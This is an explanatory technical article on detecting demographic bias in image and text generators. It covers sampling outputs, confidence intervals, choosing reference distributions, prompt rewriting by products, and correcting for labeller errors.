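# Showing users the distribution of a generative model's outputs so that they can detect bias

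## What an output distribution is and why one output hides bias

A generative model is a computer program that produces new text, pictures or other media after training on a very large body of examples. A user types a request, called a prompt, and the model returns an output, which is a picture for a text-to-image model such as Stable Diffusion and text for a language model such as GPT-4. Two requests for "a photo of a doctor" usually produce pictures of two different people because every run involves chance. An image model typically starts from random noise and refines it into a picture, and a language model picks each next word at random from candidates weighted by probability.

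Some biases in these models show up in a single output, such as an insulting caricature. Others are only a matter of how often something appears, which can't be seen in one picture. Several research groups have therefore built tools that generate many outputs for one prompt, sort them into categories and display the result.

### From outputs to attributes

A generative model's output distribution, written p(output | prompt), gives the probability of each possible output for a given prompt. Nobody can write out the whole distribution for a real image model, because there are too many possible pictures. Users mostly care about how an attribute such as apparent gender, skin tone or clothing varies across the outputs. An attribute has its own distribution, p(attribute | prompt). For example, the probability that a "doctor" picture shows a woman is the sum of the probabilities of all the pictures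 that show a woman.

An evaluator can easily estimate that number by generating N outputs, having a labeller (a person or a program) assign a value to each, and dividing the count for each value by N. *OpenBias* (D'Incà et al., 2024) automated the whole procedure for image models. The prompt has to be neutral, meaning that it leaves the attribute open, because counting women in pictures of "a female doctor" tests only whether the model follows instructions.

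Suppose that 90% of a model's "doctor" images show men. A user who generates one image will probably get a man, but a model that showed men and women equally often would also produce a man half the time, so the user learns almost nothing about the skew from one image. If the user generates four images, all four will show men with probability 0.9⁴, or about 66%, and the user then cannot tell whether the model shows women one time in ten or never. One user in ten will get a woman on the first try and may wrongly conclude that the model is not skewed.

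The same problem is less obvious in text. In *Beyond One Output*, Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked a language model for short biographies of a made-up historical figure. Any one of them would seem original when read alone, but comparing them showed that most of the characters were named Elara and most of the biographies followed the same sentence template.

### What people conclude from one output, and from many

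People draw firm conclusions from single outputs. *Why Johnny Can't Prompt* (Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues, 2023) studied how people without AI expertise design prompts for language models. Reif and colleagues quote its finding that users routinely "over-generalized from single data points". Some stopped as soon as the behaviour they wanted had appeared once, and others dropped a promising prompt after one failure. The study concerned prompt writing, not bias, but a user who judges a model by a single picture of a doctor makes the same mistake.

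It is less clear whether seeing more outputs fixes this. Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025), in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, showed 19 people at a university, nearly all graduate students, GPT-4's answers in three forms: one answer, ten plain answers, and ten answers with similar passages highlighted in matching colours. Questionnaires on workload, trust and how human the system seemed showed no statistically significant effect. The interviews were more suggestive, but mixed. One participant said that conflicting answers showed the system had no idea what it was talking about, while another took the variety as a sign of knowledge. Reif and colleagues cite this study as showing that a single response fosters undue trust, but a null result from 19 people can't support that claim.

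A sample shows what a model tends to produce, which can easily be a wrong answer or a stereotype. One question in the same experiment was a family puzzle whose correct answer is Clarissa, but eight of the ten answers that the paper prints named Keira in their first sentence. Swoopes and colleagues caution against using consistency as a proxy for accuracy.

Specialists already work with many outputs, for several reasons. Before designing GROVE, a display that merges many texts into one graph, Reif and colleagues interviewed 13 researchers with hands-on experience of language models (ten doctoral students, two industry scientists and a faculty member). Several had trouble comparing prompts or models, because a difference between two outputs may be due to chance. One complained that a single output from model A "could have also come from model B." Another wanted to find rare behaviour. Before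 programmatic access existed, she had recruited her husband and a graduate student to run prompts by hand hundreds of times. Five used models to generate synthetic data, such as film reviews, and needed to know whether the results were too uniform. One wanted outputs to match the spread of answers that real people give. Only one raised a concern close to one the public might have, asking whether a request for a picture of a man always yields a white man with short hair. This interviewee also suggested that the distribution would be useful for AI literacy.

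These researchers had no agreed definition of "distribution" for text. One had noticed that stories about a boy and his pet had varied plots but kept returning to a boy named Joe and a dog named Fido, and could not say whether such stories count as similar. The researchers did know that they wanted to learn what a typical output looks like, how far outputs spread, where they diverge, and which ones are rare but dangerous. They usually read five or ten outputs in a notebook or a text file, and they found longer lists overwhelming. All 13 were experts whom the team found through referrals, so the interviews are good evidence of what specialists need but little evidence of what anyone else needs.

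### When a skew counts as a bias

Ninety men in a hundred pictures is a measurement. Calling it a bias takes a second ingredient, a reference distribution, which is the mix against which someone judges the output. *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models* (2025) puts the definition in one line, here in simplified notation:

bias(a) = p_model(a) − p_reference(a)

where a is a value of the attribute, such as "woman". A positive result means that the value appears more often than the reference calls for. Usage in the field is not uniform, though. In their survey of the literature, Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*, reserve "bias" for the descriptive measurement of a disparity and "fairness" for the judgement about what the mix should be. The formula above puts the judgement inside the word "bias", in the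 second term. Either convention works so long as the writer states the reference.

The simplest reference is equal shares. *Interactive Discovery and Exploration of Visual Bias in Generative Text-to-Image Models* (Eschner, Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues, 2025) presents ViBEx, a tool that lets users test suspected associations in images. The paper uses a definition from D'Incà and colleagues, under which a model is unbiased if every category is equally likely given a neutral prompt, so each of K categories should have a share of 1/K. This reference needs no outside data, so it is convenient for software that must handle any prompt, but it gives odd results for many attributes. Few people think that half of all pictured adults should wear glasses, and the required shares change whenever the labeller splits a category in two.

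Real-world statistics are the main alternative standard. Smith and colleagues call this proportional representation, and the figures usually come from a census or the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. Older models did poorly by this standard too. The survey cites a 2023 study by Naik and Nushi in which only 8 of 43 occupations fell within 5% of US workforce figures. That study tested DALL-E 2 and the first version of Stable Diffusion, so its result may not hold for other models. *Exploring Bias in over 100 Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) found that newer foundation models and photorealistic models had become less biased over time.

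Using real-world statistics as a baseline also has problems. Someone must choose the population, since doctors in the United States and doctors worldwide are different groups. No statistics exist for a prompt such as "a happy person". Official figures usually count race or ethnicity, which nobody can reliably judge from a generated face, so a tool that measures skin tone is comparing it with a different attribute. And a model that exactly matches an unequal workforce will keep showing people that inequality, which many critics want to avoid.

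A third option is to ask the user for a target, as in the system described in *Who Defines Fairness?* (Nizam and Davis, 2026). The target may be equal shares, a national or global statistic, or any other mix. The system rewrites the prompt into variants in the matching proportions and measures how close the images come to the target. Nizam and Davis leave the correct target open, arguing that stakeholders can reasonably disagree about it and that the choice should at least be visible.

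In an invented example, a model receives the prompt "a photo of a nurse" and 75% of its pictures show women. In this example, official statistics put women at 88% of nurses, and a hospital making a recruitment leaflet wants 70% women, to attract more men. The last two columns apply a tolerance from *INFELM* (2025), an evaluation method for image models. The method assumes equal shares and treats a group's share as biased if it differs from the expected share by more than a fifth of the expected share.

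| Reference | Expected share of women | Difference | Women's share within tolerance? | Men's share within tolerance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50% | +25 points | No | No |
| Official statistics | 88% | −13 points | Yes | No |
| The hospital's mix | 70% | +5 points | Yes | Yes |

The same hundred pictures show too many women, too few women, or roughly the right number, depending on the expected share. In the middle row, a gap of 13 points is small relative to the expected 88% for women but large relative to the expected 12% for men, so under a relative tolerance it passes for women and fails for men. Smith and colleagues complain that most studies declare an ideal and report the distance from it without saying how much distance is acceptable. A single distance score can also hide the direction of the gap. Nizam and Davis add up the squared gaps between observed and target shares,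 and squaring removes the sign that distinguishes the first row from the second.

### Harmful skews and incidental correlations

Not every departure from a reference deserves concern. Chinchure, Shukla and colleagues (2023), in *TIBET*, observe that image models often depict a computer programmer as a man wearing glasses. They class the association with men as a societal bias and the association with glasses as an incidental correlation, which occurs in the world or in the training data but isn't harmful in itself. They still measure both, because incidental correlations make the images less diverse. Eschner and colleagues give the example of men who mostly appear with beards.

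The line is less clear than these examples suggest. Clothing, which can seem incidental, matters when the pictures show one ethnic group in suits and another in rags. Smith and colleagues list clothing, posture and signs of economic status among the cues through which models stereotype people. Whether an attribute matters depends on which group it is attached to and how viewers interpret it, and viewers in different places will interpret it differently.

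Eschner and colleagues conclude that users should decide what constitutes a bias, because automatic methods can miss some biases and flag harmless associations. This is a good argument, but users may be poorly placed to judge. Someone who shares a stereotype can look at a set of pictures that reflects it and notice nothing unusual. People from the depicted group may recognise a demeaning pattern that the user does not, and Smith and colleagues cite several studies in which participants identified such patterns in depictions of disability, race and culture. The proposal seems more defensible if it is read as allowing a tool to point out a skew while leaving the user to decide whether it is a bias.

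### Users, and the tools that came before

Developers, auditors and non-experts might all use such a display, but they need different things from it. Developers can change the model, so they want to know where a skew comes from. It also helps them to compare the outputs with the training data. Smith and colleagues cite a case in which "engineer" produced about 10% women although women made up 25% of the training examples, so the model had exaggerated the skew it learned. Auditors test a model repeatedly with chosen prompts to find harmful or skewed behaviour, and need a procedure that others can repeat. Non-experts, who have no training in machine learning, statistics or auditing, may just want a picture for a leaflet. They can reword the prompt or pick another image, but they usually aren't looking for a particular bias.

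Early tools served developers. They used visual analytics, the practice of analysing data through interactive displays that the user can filter and compare, to examine classifiers, which are programs that sort cases into categories such as good and bad credit risks. With *FairVis*, Cabrera, Epperson and colleagues (2019) let data scientists compare a classifier's error rates across subgroups, including groups defined by several features at once. In their invented example, a classifier's accuracy is between 66.6% and 72.2% for every group defined by one feature, but only 40% for one group defined by a combination of features. They hoped that the general public might benefit too, but *Visualization for Human-Centered AI Tools* (2024) describes FairVis as a tool for practitioners who already understand where bias might emerge.

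Munechika, Wang and colleagues (2022) tried to remove that requirement with *Visual Auditor*. An algorithm finds subgroups on which the classifier does unusually badly, and the display shows each as a circle, sized by the number of cases and coloured by the severity of the problem. Four data scientists and engineers rated the tool highly. However, all four were experts, and the company that supplied domain experts for the study had also helped to build the tool.

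*WordBias* (Ghai, Hoque and Mueller, 2021) examines associations rather than errors. It uses word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers so that related words lie close together. WordBias scores a word by whether it lies nearer to words such as "he" and "him" or to "she" and "her", and does the same for race, religion, age and wealth. In one embedding trained on news text, selecting the Black, Muslim and male ends of the scales produced a list that included "gun", "thugs" and "looted". Error rates can't determine whether an association is biased, so WordBias leaves that judgment to the user, who might accept the link between "queen" and female but reject the one between "teacher" and female.

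Image and text generators also present that problem of judgement, along with a practical one. A classifier comes with a table of test cases and an embedding with a fixed vocabulary, but for a generator someone must choose the prompts, wait for the outputs and label them before there is anything to plot. Eschner and colleagues attribute the scarcity of interactive tools for image models partly to the computation required. In 2025 they found that existing systems either ran automatically, with little room for the user to intervene, or offered only prompts that the designers had chosen in advance.

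## How many outputs to generate, and from which prompts

A tool can only show a sample, and two samples from the same prompt will differ by chance. The number of outputs determines how large the difference is likely to be. The wording of the prompt, any hidden rewriting of it and the generation settings determine which distribution the sample comes from.

### What a sample can show

Suppose a user generates 10 pictures of a doctor and one shows a woman. The best estimate of the share of women is 10%, but a model with a true share of 5% or 30% could easily produce the same count. A confidence interval gives the range of true shares that fit the count reasonably well. The simplest textbook formula, which adds and subtracts a margin around the estimate, is unreliable for small samples. Here it gives an interval from −9% to 29%, which includes impossible negative shares.

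The Wilson interval avoids this. It includes every true share p for which the observed share p̂ is within z standard errors of p, so that |p̂ − p| ≤ z√(p(1−p)/n). Here n is the number of outputs, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Solving for p gives the two ends of the interval:

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1−p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For one woman in 10 pictures, the top of the fraction is 0.292 ± 0.267 and the bottom is 1.384, so the interval runs from about 2% to 40%. Five women in 50 pictures is also 10%, but the interval is narrower, from about 4% to 21%. If many users each drew a sample and calculated an interval this way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true share.

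Ten pictures are enough to rule out equal shares in this case, because 50% is outside the interval. But they are far too few to tell whether the model exaggerates the skew of an occupation where women hold 30% of the jobs.

A different calculation gives an upper limit on the rate of outputs that never appear in a sample. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n outputs is (1−p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives a p of roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. A user who sees no women in 50 pictures can conclude only that the true rate is probably below about 6%.

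*Vipera* (Huang, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for auditing image models and illustrates it with an imaginary auditor, who generates 15 pictures of doctors, finds only men, and saves the chart as evidence. The chart shows a skew, but a model that produces a woman almost one time in five could still give this result.

These calculations account only for random variation between samples, not for labelling mistakes, and they assume that the outputs are independent. Ten biographies from ten separate requests are independent, but ten from one conversation may not be, because the model's earlier answers are part of its input and can lead it to vary the next one.

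### Sample sizes in real tools

Huang and colleagues interviewed five people with auditing experience, who usually reviewed about 10 images at once, though one had generated around 300, with 30 for each of 10 occupations. Eschner and colleagues' tool, ViBEx, generates 50 images for each of the two concepts a user wants to compare, such as "woman" and "man". They chose 50 because earlier research had used that number and their system could process it reasonably fast. In two of their three user studies of GROVE, Reif and colleagues gave participants 20 texts per prompt and scored the answers against those same texts. These studies therefore tested how well people read a sample and can't show whether 20 texts are enough to represent the model.

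Audits without a live user can generate more outputs. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestri, 2026) generated 400 pictures per prompt from each of two commercial models.

| Outputs | Where used | 95% interval if 10% show women | Highest plausible share if none do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Typical review by Vipera's interviewees | 2% to 40% | 26% |
| 20 | GROVE reading tasks, per prompt | 3% to 30% | 14% |
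| 50 | ViBEx, per concept | 4% to 21% | 6% |
| 400 | Balestri, per prompt and model | 7% to 13% | 0.7% |

The last column uses the exact formula, which gives somewhat lower figures than 3/n when the sample is small.

ViBEx also generates only five images when a user tests a further prompt, such as "a smiling person". If one of the five shows a woman, the Wilson interval for the share of women runs from about 4% to 62%. Eschner and colleagues checked the results of their expert sessions by generating 50 new images for each of 20 suspected biases. All four biases that experts had found with five-image tests held up, and the team concluded that five images give reliable insight, but four cases are weak evidence for that. Five images can reliably reveal only a strong skew. If a model shows men 90% of the time, men will be the majority in 99% of five-image tests, but if it shows men 60% of the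 time, women will be the majority in almost a third of them.

Generating new images for the check was also a good idea because a second sample exposes most false alarms. Someone who looks at 20 unrelated attributes in one sample has about a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" skew at the 95% level, even if the model has none.

### Precision, cost and waiting time

Precise estimates are expensive because the margin of error shrinks only with the square root of the sample size. For a share near 50%, 100 outputs give a margin of about 10 points either way, and 400 give about 5. OpenAI's *Image generation* guide lists prices for its GPT Image 2 model from $0.006 for a low-quality square picture to $0.211 for a high-quality one. At those prices, 50 pictures cost between $0.30 and $10.55, and 400 cost between $2.40 and $84.40. Complex prompts can take up to two minutes each, according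 to the guide, although a tool can send several requests at once.

ViBEx reduces waiting by generating its 100 comparison images once per session. CLIP then scores the stored images against any description the user types, which takes about a second and a half. But the stored images may not contain what the user is asking about. In one session the user tested for "black person" when none of the images showed anyone with dark skin, and CLIP gave its highest score to a dark silhouette. The five-image tests are meant for such cases, but generating their images can take a few minutes.

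Vipera saves time by drafting its initial outline of what the images contain from only four of them, chosen at random. Huang and colleagues chose that number after internal trials. An object that appears in one image in ten will be missing from all four about two-thirds of the time, so the outline often misses rare content. Users can add their own categories, which Vipera then applies to the full set.

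With text, how much a person can read often limits the number of outputs. A larger sample makes a bar chart more stable, but GROVE draws every output as a separate path, and Reif and colleagues report that extra outputs can tangle the graph. They also caution that even a sample of hundreds may miss rare outputs.

None of these three displays shows a margin of error. Vipera draws plain stacked bars, ViBEx colours each concept by its estimated bias, and GROVE sizes words by the number of outputs that contain them. A Vipera user might see women in 3 of 15 pictures for one prompt and 6 of 15 for another and conclude that the wording matters, when chance could easily produce the gap. Adding an interval to each bar would be easy, but non-experts might misread it.

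### Neutral prompts, paired prompts and languages

In *GLEaN*, Ding, Bent and Wendell (2026) computed averaged portraits from Stable Diffusion XL's outputs for 40 neutral prompts, including "nurse", "refugee" and "elite". Their software discards pictures in which it detects no face or the person is turned sideways, and they removed clip-art by hand from the results for "receptionist", where it dominated. The portraits therefore represent the model's front-facing, mostly photographic output.

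Paired prompts differ in one word or phrase, so a difference between their outputs that is too large to be chance must come from that change. Vipera suggests such swaps, such as replacing "doctor" with "nurse", and applies the same categories to both sets of images. Pairs can also reveal biases about things that have no gender or ethnicity. *When Cars Have Stereotypes* (2025) compared a plain prompt for an everyday object with nine versions that each added an age, gender or ethnicity. It covered eight objects and five models, including GPT Image-1 and Stable Diffusion XL, and measured how much each added term changed the pictures. If one group's version barely differs from the plain one, the model is in effect drawing the object for that group by default.

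Some prompts suggest a group without naming it. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) uses surnames and places as well as occupations. Such prompts are closer to how people write, but a surname or a place may also suggest a social class, so the cause of a difference in the outputs is harder to identify.

The language of the prompt also affects how skewed the outputs are. *BAFIS* (2026) compared English and German occupation prompts. German prompts reduced the gender skew in every group of occupations except service and hospitality, but they increased the ethnic skew. The gender result also depended on the model and the phrasing. Playground v2.5 and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium produced more than 80% male faces for German prompts that named the job directly. German job titles usually have a masculine and a feminine form, so a literal translation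 of a neutral English prompt may not be neutral.

### Several wordings of one question

Balestri's audit shows most clearly why one wording isn't enough. It tested GPT Image 1.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image (Nano Banana), in the versions available on 28 January 2026. The four prompts were "a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone", each followed by "photorealistic". Each model generated 400 pictures per prompt, for a total of 3,200 across both models. A face-analysis program classified apparent gender using only two categories.

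| Prompt | Women, GPT Image 1.5 | Women, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image |
|---|---|---|
| a human being | 0.8% | 86.5% |
| a person | 36.2% | 99.0% |
| an individual | 8.0% | 89.8% |
| someone | 72.5% | 99.5% |
| All four | 29.4% | 93.7% |

A user who tested GPT Image 1.5 only with "someone" would conclude that it favours women, and one who tried "a human being" would conclude that it almost never shows them. Chance can't explain differences this large, since the Wilson interval is about 68% to 77% for "someone" and 32% to 41% for "a person". Generating another thousand pictures from one of these prompts would make its estimate more precise but wouldn't show that the other prompts behave differently. When the question is about a concept, it is usually better to divide a fixed number of pictures among several wordings than to generate them all from one. Pooling results can also mislead. Across both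 models, 61.5% of the pictures showed women, which looks like a mild skew but combines two strong skews in opposite directions.

The program classified about 96% of the people in each model's pictures as white. It found no Black people in Gemini's 1,600 pictures, so by the rule of three the rate is below about 0.2% for this mix of prompts, provided that the labels are right. Skin colour, which was measured separately, was less uniform. About 90% of GPT Image 1.5's people fell into the two lightest of six skin types, but for "a person" most of Gemini's fell into the third type or darker. Balestri notes that makeup, which was common on the women, may have darkened the measured colour.

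OpenAI has since released GPT Image 2 and 2.5, so these figures may not describe its current products. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026) covers 27 image systems released between 2022 and 2026, including GPT Image 2 and Google's Nano Banana Pro. It crosses 14 ethnic or national terms with two sexes and eight occupations and generates five pictures for each combination. Five is a small sample, but pooling the combinations gives 140 pictures per occupation for each system. Further prompts leave out one of the terms to show the system's default. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) looks at gender in occupation pictures across model generations, and its title contradicts the improvement reported by the study of more than 100 image models. The two studies tested different models and prompts, so both may be right about what they measured, but neither can replace testing the model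 that a person uses.

### Temperature and other settings

Temperature, written T, adjusts a language model's next-word probabilities. Before picking a word, the model raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a model is about to write a pronoun for a doctor and gives "he" 70% and "she" 30% at a temperature of 1. At 0.5, "he" rises to 84%, and at 0.1 it is above 99.9%. At 2, it falls to 60%. Because a low temperature makes a moderate skew nearly total, a tool that uses one to get repeatable outputs will exaggerate bias compared with a product that runs at a higher temperature.

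Raising the temperature doesn't always make outputs more varied. Reif and colleagues prompted a model to name a Greek god or goddess at temperatures from 0.1 to 0.9, and every output named Zeus, with only the phrasing changing. If one answer is overwhelmingly likely at a temperature of 1, lower temperatures won't bring out the others. GROVE lets users set the temperature and compare the results, so they can quickly check whether a skew depends on temperature.

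Many image models also have a guidance scale, which sets how closely the picture follows the prompt. Higher values usually reduce variety. Ding and colleagues used a guidance scale of 8.0 and 50 refinement steps for every prompt. The random seed determines the starting noise, so reusing a seed with the same settings normally reproduces the same picture. This helps when comparing prompts, but 50 runs of one prompt with the same seed count as only one sample. Commercial services offer fewer controls. OpenAI's include quality levels, and a tool that uses low-quality drafts to save money measures the model only at that level. The mix of people may differ at other levels.

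### Products that rewrite the prompt

Many commercial products change the user's prompt before the image model receives it. In July 2022, OpenAI changed DALL-E 2 so that its pictures of people would better reflect the diversity of the world's population, ForkLog reported. According to OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*, the company applied the technique "at the system level" when a prompt such as "firefighter" described a person without giving race or gender, so it affected only neutral prompts. OpenAI didn't explain how the technique worked. In its internal tests, users were 12 times as likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds after the change, but without the starting figure nobody can tell how diverse the pictures became.

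Later products rewrote prompts openly. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* describes ChatGPT rewriting the user's text before DALL-E 3 receives it, partly to get better pictures and partly to enforce rules such as removing the names of public figures. Microsoft's *Prompt transformation* documentation states that developers using its Azure service could not turn the rewriting off, and that the same prompt could produce different rewrites. OpenAI's *Image generation* tool documentation states that with newer models, the chat model, such as GPT-5.5, still revises the prompt automatically.

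Rewriting adds a second source of chance. If r stands for a possible rewrite, the distribution that the user sees is

p(output | prompt) = Σ p(r | prompt) × p(output | r)

with the sum running over all rewrites. A tool that obtains one rewrite and generates 50 pictures from it has sampled only one term of this sum. It needs to submit the original prompt afresh each time.

Hidden instructions can also make bias worse. Some newer image models use a language model to interpret the user's prompt, and developers give that language model a standing instruction called a system prompt. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (2025) found that removing the default system prompt substantially reduced the demographic terms in the model's interpretation of neutral prompts. For occupations, the attributes in that interpretation matched those in the finished picture 64% of the time.

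The right version to test depends on the purpose of the test. Eschner and colleagues chose Stable Diffusion 3 because it has no built-in prompt changes, which makes sense for studying the model itself. Someone choosing a picture for a leaflet needs the distribution of the whole product, including any changes it makes to the prompt. Balestri used the companies' programming interfaces at default settings and describes this as typical user behaviour, but most people type into a chat window, where a chat model may revise the request first, so the percentages in the chat products could be quite different. OpenAI and Microsoft return the revised prompt to developers, so a tool built on these services could display it beside each picture and let users see whether "a doctor" had become "a female doctor".

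## How outputs are sorted into categories that can be counted

An image model doesn't label its outputs, so a labeller has to sort them by apparent gender before a bar chart can show the counts. Image grids and composite portraits, which merge many generated faces into one, can skip this step because viewers judge the pictures by eye. Most other displays depend on a labeller, and its mistakes will look like properties of the image model.

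### People and trained face classifiers

People can label the pictures by hand. In *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (2025), four annotators independently labelled pictures of five occupations from DALL-E 3 and Imagen 4, then settled their disagreements by discussion. They could choose "ambiguous" for gender and "other/unknown" for race. The study measured how well they agreed with Fleiss' kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

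The annotators' agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.82 for gender and 0.74 for race. These values are high, since 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. But four people with the same assumptions can make the same mistake, so high agreement doesn't prove that the labels are accurate. Labelling by hand is also too slow for a tool that has to produce a chart while the user waits.

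A face classifier is faster. It finds a face, scores it for each category and picks the category with the highest score, using patterns it learned from photographs that people had labelled. *DiffusionWorldViewer* (De Simone, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2023) used a classifier called FairFace to chart the people in Stable Diffusion's pictures. FairFace has two gender groups, seven racial groups and nine age groups. Its training fixed these categories, so it can't classify clothing or setting.

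These classifiers also have trouble with crowds, so Balestri analysed only the largest face in each picture. Accuracy falls when a classifier has to get several attributes right at once. In *Measuring Fairness in Generative Models* (2021), accuracy was 98% for gender alone but 66% for the combination of gender, black hair, smiling and a fringe.

### How CLIP matches pictures to descriptions

CLIP can sort pictures into categories using only a written description of each category. It has an image encoder, which turns a picture into a vector (a list of several hundred numbers), and a text encoder, which turns a description into a vector of the same length. OpenAI trained the two together on pictures with captions, so that a picture's vector is closer in direction to the vector of its own caption than to the vectors of other captions.

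Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point the same way. For a picture vector v and a text vector t,

cos(v, t) = (v₁t₁ + v₂t₂ + … + vₙtₙ) / (|v| × |t|)

where |v| is the length of v, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. If v were (3, 4) and t were (4, 3), the top would be 24 and both lengths would be 5, so the similarity would be 24/25, or 0.96. Vectors that point in the same direction score 1, and vectors at right angles score 0.

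Ding and colleagues used CLIP to count the men and women in the individual pictures behind GLEaN's composite portraits. They wrote four descriptions for each gender, such as "a photo of a woman" and "a female face". For each picture they computed all eight similarities and averaged the four for each gender, giving two scores, s_man and s_woman. A function called softmax then turned the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

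p(woman) = e^(s_woman/τ) / (e^(s_woman/τ) + e^(s_man/τ))

Here τ is a temperature, set to 0.02. Suppose a picture scores 0.25 for "man" and 0.20 for "woman". Dividing the gap of 0.05 by 0.02 gives 2.5, which makes the probability of "man" 92.4%. With τ at 1, the same scores would give only 51.2%. The program records only the more probable gender, so the picture counts as one man at either temperature. CLIP's accuracy on such pictures may differ from 92.4% and would have to be measured against human labels.

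This procedure has no "neither" category, so it would label even a picture of an empty chair as a man or a woman. GLEaN avoids that case by first discarding pictures without a detectable face. *Latent Directions* (López Olmos, Neophytou and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar problem with wedding pictures. CLIP's only available labels were "a Western wedding" and "an Indian wedding", which didn't match what the pictures showed, so the study used human judgments instead.

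CLIP is biased too. *Evaluating CLIP* (2021) found that it attached labels such as "executive" and "doctor" more often to men. If the association also works in reverse, CLIP could label an ambiguous face "man" because of a white coat, and its bias would appear in the chart as the image model's.

### Asking a multimodal language model

A multimodal language model accepts pictures as well as text, so a tool can ask it about each picture. For *BiasIG*, a bias test for image models, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked such a model about sex, race and age in turn. If the language model answered "unknown" or found no person, the program cleared the conversation and tried again, and it discarded pictures that kept failing.

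Discarding unclear pictures can distort the result. Suppose 100 pictures show 60 people who look like men, 20 who look like women and 20 who are hard to classify. Without the last group, the chart shows 25% women, but the share in the full set could be from 20% to 40%.

The questions can also be open-ended. In *Evaluating Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2024), a model answered questions about each person's gender, race and age, and the researchers then grouped its answers into preset values. *Quantifying Bias in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Vice, Akhtar and colleagues, 2023) used no preset values. A model called BLIP captioned each picture, and the researchers removed irrelevant words, merged synonyms and counted the remaining words. For the image model Kandinsky, "man" appeared 2,033 times and "woman" 536 times, although the prompts were gender-neutral. The ten most common words also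 included "glasses" and "beard", which nobody had asked about. But captions leave out most of what is in a picture, so something with a low count may still be common in the pictures.

### Measuring skin tone

A program can measure skin tone without assigning anyone a race. The Monk scale, by the sociologist Ellis Monk, has ten reference shades from 1 (lightest) to 10 (darkest). It is an alternative to the Fitzpatrick scale, which has six types and represents darker skin poorly. A dermatologist developed the Fitzpatrick scale in 1975 to estimate how skin responds to ultraviolet light.

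Ding and colleagues' program first marks the skin area of the face, leaving out the eyes, lips and nose. It converts the pixels to CIELAB, a colour system with one number for lightness (L) and two for hue and strength of colour (a and b). In CIELAB, colours that are equally far apart look roughly equally different. The program takes the median colour and computes its distance from each reference shade k:

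distance = √((L − L_k)² + (a − a_k)² + (b − b_k)²)

Each person's score is the number of the nearest shade. In their user study, Ding and colleagues showed some participants a table with the average score for each prompt. A set with half its people at 2 and half at 8 has the same average as a set with everyone at 5, but a chart with a bar for each shade would show the difference.

Lighting also affects the measured skin tone. Balestri cites experiments in which lighting, cameras and backgrounds shifted the apparent tone by more than one Monk step. To reduce this effect, Balestri's program adjusts the colours of each picture, using the brightest background pixels as an estimate of white. This should help with an ordinary indoor scene but could adjust the colours incorrectly if the background is a brightly coloured wall. Ding and colleagues describe no lighting correction. If Stable Diffusion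 XL tends to draw prisoners in dim cells, shadow could account for some of the darker skin they measured for "prisoner".

### How accurate the labellers are

Luo and colleagues tested several labellers on 1,000 generated pictures, using labels that ten annotators had cross-checked. The pictures covered all the sex, race and age groups in their scheme.

| Labeller | Sex | Race | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
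| CLIP | 87.2% | 71.4% | 37.9% |
| BLIP-2 | 97.4% | 77.1% | 69.6% |
| MiniCPM-V-2 | 98.2% | 88.5% | 32.4% |
| MiniCPM-V-2.5 | 100% | 78.9% | 61.5% |
| InternVL | 100% | 74.3% | 82.1% |
| InternVL with extra training | 100% | 98.6% | 95.2% |

The scheme had only three age groups, so CLIP's 37.9% for age is barely better than guessing. The extra training used about 195,000 labelled face photographs and made by far the largest difference for race. These figures measure how often a labeller matches the annotators when it must choose from two sexes and four races. They don't measure how it labels people who fit none of the options.

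A model's overall accuracy can conceal very poor accuracy for some groups. *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested the multimodal model LLaVA on photographs of real people. LLaVA identified race correctly for 98.9% of East Asian faces, 79.6% of white faces, 24.3% of Latino faces and 8.5% of Southeast Asian faces. If 20 of 100 pictures showed Southeast Asian people, a labeller with 8.5% accuracy would correctly identify about two of them.

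### Correcting for labelling errors

Even an accurate labeller can noticeably distort a chart. Suppose 100 of 1,000 pictures show women, the other 900 show men, and the labeller is right 95% of the time for each group. It correctly labels 95 of the women but also labels 45 of the men as women. The chart therefore shows 140 women, or 14%, when the true share is 10%.

Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023), in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, give the general formula. If p is the true share of women, and a_w and a_m are the labeller's accuracy for women and men, the expected share on the chart is

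observed = p × a_w + (1 − p) × (1 − a_m)

Solving for p gives the correction:

p = (observed − (1 − a_m)) / (a_w − (1 − a_m))

In the example, this is (0.14 − 0.05) / (0.95 − 0.05), or 10%. When the labeller is equally accurate for both groups, its errors move the measured shares towards 50%, so the image model looks more balanced than it is.

Teo and colleagues tested the correction on pictures that people had labelled by hand. For one Stable Diffusion prompt, 18.6% of the faces were women's. The estimate from CLIP's labels was 20.3%, and the correction brought it to 18.7%. The error was much larger for the face generator StyleGAN2 with a less accurate classifier, which correctly labelled 80% of women and 92% of men. The estimate from its labels was 53.2% women when the true share was 64.2%, so a clear skew looked close to an even split. The correction raised the estimate to 63.6%.

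The formula works only if both accuracy figures are right. Suppose a labeller correctly labels 80% of women and 99% of men, and 10% of the pictures show women. The chart shows 8.9% women. With the two separate figures, the formula recovers 10%, but a user who knows only their average, 89.5%, and applies it to both groups gets −2%.

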